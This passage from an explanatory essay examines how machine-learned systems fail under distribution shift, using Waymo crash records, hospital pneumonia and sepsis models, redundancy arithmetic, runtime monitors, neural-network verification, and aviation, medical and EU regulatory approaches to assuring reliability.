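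One of those four happened near a school in Santa Monica, where a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting a child. Federal investigators opened an inquiry, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The crash was the only one of the 78 in which a moving Waymo hit someone or something and might plausibly share the blame.

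Most of the other possible mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, and the car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A Cruise car made the opposite mistake in 2023, when it pulled over with a woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

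A driverless car usually abstains by stopping. Unlike the reply "I don't know", this leaves an obstacle on the road. The car therefore needs to detect the edge of its operational domain and have a safe way to stop when it gets there.

Waymo's published crash rates would not include the pickup truck's fall, because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. They also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports that Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and that more incidents followed. It also describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

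One fault can also affect many cars at once. In April 2026, cars run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The usual confidence intervals for crash rates assume that crashes are independent, so they don't account for a fault that the whole fleet shares.

### New cities, snow and software updates

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate. Atlanta provides some evidence. In the first 5.4 million miles there, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, a statistically significant difference, according to Waymo (2026). They had no crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 over the same distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result. Waymo also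 chose the city and reviewed its cars before launching there, so Atlanta is weak evidence about an arbitrary new location.

The IIHS study's early crash rate for Austin was slightly above the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes, too few to support any conclusion about the city. By June 2026, after 21.1 million miles, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark. The two studies count different kinds of crash.

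Snow is a larger gap. Waymo acknowledges that its five areas get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. Its cars have since reached Denver, where winters are snowy. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, describes a crash there in August in which a human driver hit a Waymo from behind as it yielded to a pedestrian. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts criticize the cars for using only urban roads the company has already mapped.

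Waymo combines the results of all its software versions. Its estimate of the reduction in serious crashes has been steady, at 92% in the March 2026 release (Waymo, 2026), then 94% and 95%. But each release includes all earlier miles, so good earlier results could hide a recent decline in safety.

The difference between two releases is more informative. From April to June 2026, the cars drove about 51 million miles. The published figures imply that they had no new crashes with serious injuries, while human drivers would have had about eight over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of having none, although some police reports may still have been missing. So three months of driving is enough to detect a return to the human rate of serious crashes. A week is too short, because human drivers would have only about one such crash in the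 4 million miles that Waymo's cars covered each week.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Waymo runs its own cars and can decide where they go, but a company that makes hospital software usually trains a model once and supplies it to many hospitals with different patients, equipment and practices. An *external validation* tests the finished model at a hospital that contributed none of the training data. Mukundan and colleagues argue that the evidence should also cover the time period and workflow in which a hospital will use the model.

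In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested how well neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays perform on X-rays from other hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each network by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it. In three of five comparisons, networks did significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital outside their training data. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

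The higher score was partly due to a shortcut. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied roughly nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia but only about one in five of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, gave an AUROC of 0.861. The networks could easily have used the source of an X-ray as a cue, because a network trained to identify it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

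Combining data from several hospitals is a common way to make a model more general. Here it added a misleading cue, and a random split put the same cue in the test data. The Indiana images exposed the problem because knowing that an X-ray came from Indiana does not help rank it against others from Indiana.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic trained the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.63 from a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

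At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all those with sepsis.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. A different threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Label shift alone cannot explain the lower score either, because the AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is. Something else must have differed, such as the patients, the records or the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic, so concept shift may account for part of the drop.

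The timing of the scores mattered even more. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined about 77,000 hospital stays. When the team counted scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders this test for infection often already suspects sepsis. Much of the model's apparent skill may therefore have come from the actions of the doctors it was meant to warn.

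Epic revised the model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, relied less on antibiotic orders and was meant to be trained on each hospital's own data. Local training replaces a broad claim about every hospital with a narrower one that each hospital can check. It would not remove a cue like the blood culture, because the local records contain it too.

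A model that ranks patients poorly may still produce alerts that help them. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed staff the alerts from Epic's model for some patients and hid them for others. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when staff, including pharmacists, received the alerts and 3.0 hours when they did not. The trial tested the model and the pharmacists' involvement together, so another hospital might not get the same benefit from the model alone.

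### Theory and the field record

The hospital results closely match the theory of distribution shift. Good scores at the original hospitals did not guarantee good scores elsewhere, and testing on labelled cases from the new hospital revealed the problem at once. The theory does not predict how large the loss will be. An AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana is much worse than 0.931 but still far better than chance.

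Waymo's cars have had few serious crashes, and their record has held up in Atlanta, though no theorem guaranteed either result. This does not contradict the lower bounds, because city traffic is evidently much easier than their worst cases, at least for a company that chooses its streets and watches its cars closely. The record is also that of a whole system, including maps, several kinds of sensor and remote staff who can advise a car in an unusual situation, so it does not show how well the learned components would do on their own.

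The record also does not come close to showing the failure rate expected of airliners, whose target is one failure per billion hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no serious crash in that time, the 3/p rule would support only a claim of fewer than one per 3.6 million hours.

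## How safety engineers and regulators argue for reliability

Engineers make airliners safe by combining imperfect parts so that no single failure causes an accident. They then argue from the design that accidents will be rare. The 2025 National Academies report examines whether this approach can work with learned components. It compares an image classifier that is right 97.0% of the time with a common requirement of one failure in a billion, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

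A 3% error rate is 30 million times the required rate. The comparison is rough, but the corrections it needs are tiny relative to a factor of 30 million. The 97.0% figure comes from a 2019 model and matches its "top-five" score, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the model's five best guesses. The model's first guess was right only about 84% of the time. Newer classifiers do better, and many of their mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would endanger nobody.

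The committee's report found that learned components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. A situation that makes up a millionth of the training data barely affects the average error, even if errors in that situation kill people. Performance also varies across the operational domain, and a system will sometimes leave that domain. Methods for detecting when it has left assume that the training data varied in every important way that new conditions will differ, which nobody can check before deployment.

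Safety engineers start by setting a *tolerable risk*, the level society will accept for a given use, and divide it among the components. They can include a learned component in this calculation by using its risk. Bensalem and colleagues point out that this risk equals the "probability of failure on demand" in a major safety standard, provided the inputs follow the distribution encountered in use. The engineers then need a design that tolerates the component's failures.

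### Redundancy and shared causes

Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, one using a camera and one using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The car brakes if either detects someone. Each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as the failure of a shared power supply, both miss about one pedestrian in 10,000. Adding a third detector on the same power supply would barely help. For all three to miss only one pedestrian in a billion, shared causes would have to account for less than a millionth of each detector's misses.

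Two detectors can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose that 1% of pedestrians appear in fog, where each detector misses 10% of them, and that neither detector misses anyone in clear weather. Each detector then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both miss 1% of the pedestrians in fog, or one pedestrian in 10,000 overall.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar effect in conventional software in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and each version ran on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of these inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. Neural networks trained on similar data probably tend to fail on the same inputs too. The National Academies committee therefore suggests adding sensors such as radar and lidar, which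 can work well when a camera does not.

Assuming independence also lets engineers skip most of the testing. By the 3/p rule, testing each detector takes about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss, while testing the pair directly would take about 3 million. Engineers who multiply the rates therefore need separate evidence that the detectors fail independently.

### Restricted domains

In the fog example, the car could avoid every miss by staying parked in fog, but a sensor or a person must first recognise the fog. If they overlook one foggy trip in 20, both detectors still miss about one pedestrian in 200,000.

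A map and a clock can usually keep a car on certain streets during the day, although a routing error put a Waymo on a freeway it was not qualified to use. Other boundaries are harder to enforce because a declared domain lists only the conditions that somebody thought of. For example, a domain defined by weather, light and type of road has no entry for a truck painted with life-size pedestrians.

There are also too many combinations of conditions inside the domain to test them all. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, expects developers to evaluate a model on every pair of the parameters that define its domain. Ten parameters of five values each have almost 10 million combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values. Fifty well-chosen tests can cover all the pairs, but at most 6,000 of the 15,000 possible triples. A landing system that fails only when rain, low sun and a steep approach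 occur together might therefore pass.

### Monitors and safe states

A *runtime monitor* checks a system while it operates and switches to a simpler backup when necessary. Suppose a learned planner steers a car at speed v, and the monitor brakes whenever a stationary obstacle comes within

vt + v²/2a,

where t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. At 25 miles per hour, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, this distance is 16 metres. An engineer can prove that the car will stop in time without analysing the planner at all, which makes monitors attractive for large neural networks.

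The proof holds only if the brakes deliver the stated deceleration. If a slippery road halves it, the car needs 26 metres to stop, so a monitor set to 16 metres brakes too late. The monitor must also detect the obstacle. If the planner and the monitor rely on the same learned detector, neither will respond to a pedestrian that the detector misses. A wider margin makes the monitor more robust but causes more unnecessary braking, which puts the cars behind at risk.

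The backup also needs a safe state to reach. A car can usually stop, although a stopped car on a freeway is a hazard. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup must be able to fly and land it. If the backup is a person, the design depends on that person's attention. The National Academies committee notes that human controllers can lose track of the situation and miss signs of danger.

### Proofs about a neural network

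Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tested. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored the right advice for each situation in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers later trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

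In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks. One concerns cases where another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft being advised, with both at high speed. They proved that 42 of the networks do not advise "clear of conflict" for any combination of values in this range. Their program found a violation of another property.

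The method works because each of a network's 300 neurons either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once the program fixes which neurons do each, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether any input breaks the property. There are 2^300 (about 10^90) possible patterns, so the program has to rule out huge groups of them at once. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

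Their proof covers a specification stated in terms of five numbers. It does not establish that the sensors measure those numbers correctly, that the other aircraft will hold its course or that the chosen turn will prevent a collision. At the speeds in the property, the two aircraft would meet in less than a second. The proof also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but an aircraft's computer rounds its results. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can cause violations in networks that a verifier has approved.

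A camera system is hard even to specify, because nobody can write a formula for which images contain a pedestrian. The National Academies committee observes that training examples take the place of a written specification. Engineers therefore often prove *local robustness*, which means that no small change to a particular image changes the network's answer. If the network wrongly labels a photograph of a pedestrian "clear", the proof guarantees that it gives every slightly altered copy the same wrong label.

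Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. An international competition in 2022 included an image classifier with 138 million weights. Each test varied a single photograph, with changes ranging from one pixel to slight shifts in all 150,528 pixel values. Bensalem and colleagues wrote a year later that these methods remained limited either in the size of the network or in how many input values could change. The National Academies committee also called for research on larger-scale verification. It is therefore practical to prove properties of small networks with a few meaningful inputs, but proofs about large vision networks cover only slight variations of chosen images.

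### European aviation guidance

Regulators have to decide how much evidence of these kinds is enough. EASA's answer for aviation is *learning assurance*, a planned process for showing that developers have found and corrected errors in training, and that the model is robust and generalises well enough. It extends existing methods for assuring aviation software, which trace each piece of code to a written requirement.

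One of EASA's objectives concerns generalisation bounds, which are upper limits from learning theory on a model's error on new data. The classical bounds are usually too loose to be informative for large networks, so a developer would need fresh test data or a compact description of the trained model to get a useful one. Neither approach accounts for a change in the data distribution, so EASA also looks for evidence that the data are complete and representative of the declared domain.

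Its guidance addresses distribution shift. For example, if a developer wants to move a function approved for one airport to another, the objective on generalisation bounds applies again, as do several objectives on data. But engineers still have to judge which parameters describe an airport. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) objects that developers get no further guidance on defining the domain, and proposes its own method.

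EASA responds to the gap of 30 million by excluding the most critical uses. Under its 2024 concept paper, it will not initially accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels for airborne systems, which cover failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous. The limit is stricter for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, partly because methods for meeting the objective on generalisation bounds are less mature. EASA also acknowledged that practical ways of showing compliance still needed research.

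None of this guidance is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper that extends the guidance to systems whose human user may be remote or absent.

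In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) adds that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It recommends asking whether that person could realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions. The evidence required for software tools used in safety-related work should depend on how much people rely on the output. If someone fully and independently checks every output, the tool may not need its own qualification.

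### Planned changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated instead on how to handle models that may need to change after approval. A significant change to medical software normally requires a new submission, which discourages makers from retraining a model when patients or equipment change. Since 2022, federal law has allowed makers to include a *predetermined change control plan* with the original submission. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for retraining and testing, and the likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission.

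For example, the maker of a skin-cancer program might plan to retrain it for a new camera and release the new version only if it detects at least 90% of cancers in fresh photographs. With 300 cancers in the test, the margin of error at that detection rate is about 3.4 percentage points. The plan requires new labelled data, consistent with the theory, and it addresses only a distribution shift that the maker expected.

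Repeated updates also give a bad model more chances to pass. If the maker tries ten unacceptable versions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The FDA and the maker must therefore decide how strict each test should be, as well as which changes the plan should allow.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many industries. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no maximum error rate, but makers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article mentions redundancy, such as backup plans, as a way to achieve robustness. Other articles require risk management and data that are sufficiently representative of the intended use. Mukundan and colleagues point to a clause in Article 10 on assumptions about what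 the data measure and represent.

These duties do not yet apply. Under the original timetable, set out by the Council of the EU, most high-risk rules were to start in August 2026 or August 2027. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that some other new rules took effect on 2 December 2026. For aircraft and cars, the Act works through sector rules instead of applying its high-risk requirements directly, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to those requirements.

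The Act's rules on data address the risk that training data do not represent the conditions of use. The Act lets makers, assessors and eventually courts decide what is representative and what accuracy is appropriate. This flexibility also keeps the law compatible with the impossibility theorems, because a duty to reach an appropriate level of accuracy does not require a proof that every answer is correct. Boche and colleagues warn that some legal demands may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware if trustworthiness means verifiably correct results for problems with real-valued inputs, but they acknowledge that this standard is strict and that others are easier to meet.

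### Safety cases for cars

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Its main claim might be that a car is safe enough to carry passengers in Phoenix during the day. That claim depends on narrower ones, such as that the car detects pedestrians, recognises the limits of the conditions it is designed for, and can always reach a safe stop. Test results, proofs or field data support each narrower claim.

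UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, requires such a case and lists topics the case must cover. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements during operation that could expose a false assumption. It does not set a maximum crash rate, but EU rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles suggest a benchmark of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, this is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

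Safety cases handle the limits on learning better than single tests do, because engineers can state every assumption and attach evidence to it. But the assumptions limit how confident anyone should be in the case. If a case depends on ten assumptions, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false. If a false assumption raises the failure rate to one in 1,000, the expected failure rate is about one in 10,000, even if engineers correctly derived a rate of one in a billion from the assumptions.

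A reviewer therefore has to judge the assumptions as well as the calculations. The National Academies committee notes that the whole approach depends on the system operating in environments similar to those its designers considered. Monitoring after release can reveal that this is no longer true, though sometimes only after an accident.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose language model has no such bounded environment. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts that are 1,000 tokens long, and users keep finding new tasks. A failure rate measured on one set of prompts applies to that mix, and nobody can specify in advance the mix that future users will produce.

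Safety engineers' methods carry over only partly to machine learning. A second model can check the first, but two models trained on similar text are likely to fail on many of the same inputs. An attacker who can try repeatedly will also search for prompts on which both fail, so how often they fail together on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how often they will under attack. A developer can forbid certain uses, but enforcing the ban requires a classifier that recognises them, and that classifier also makes errors.

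Refusing to answer is often a safe state for a chatbot, but an agent that stops after moving half of a company's records to a new database could leave them in a worse condition than before. Formal verification is also of limited use, because nobody has a precise specification of a harmful answer. The National Academies committee, which reviewed work up to the end of 2024, concluded that the performance of these models fell short of safety standards. It added that their scale made it virtually impossible to trace an output to its causes.

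The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet them. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, examines how the code assigns responsibility for the most serious risks. Under the code, developers must make people responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and must give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. According to the report, such measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. They can ensure that a known danger has an owner, but they do not establish an error rate, and the code lets developers propose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

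A developer or user can make a stronger claim about a single use. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model only to summarise discharge notes. It can have doctors check summaries of notes drawn at random from its own records. If 3,000 independent summaries contain no serious error, this supports a claim that the rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000 for that hospital, that version of the model and those instructions. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "validity case" for each such claim, which would also specify what happens if the evidence fails. The hospital might then have to gather more evidence, permit a narrower use, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it has already made.
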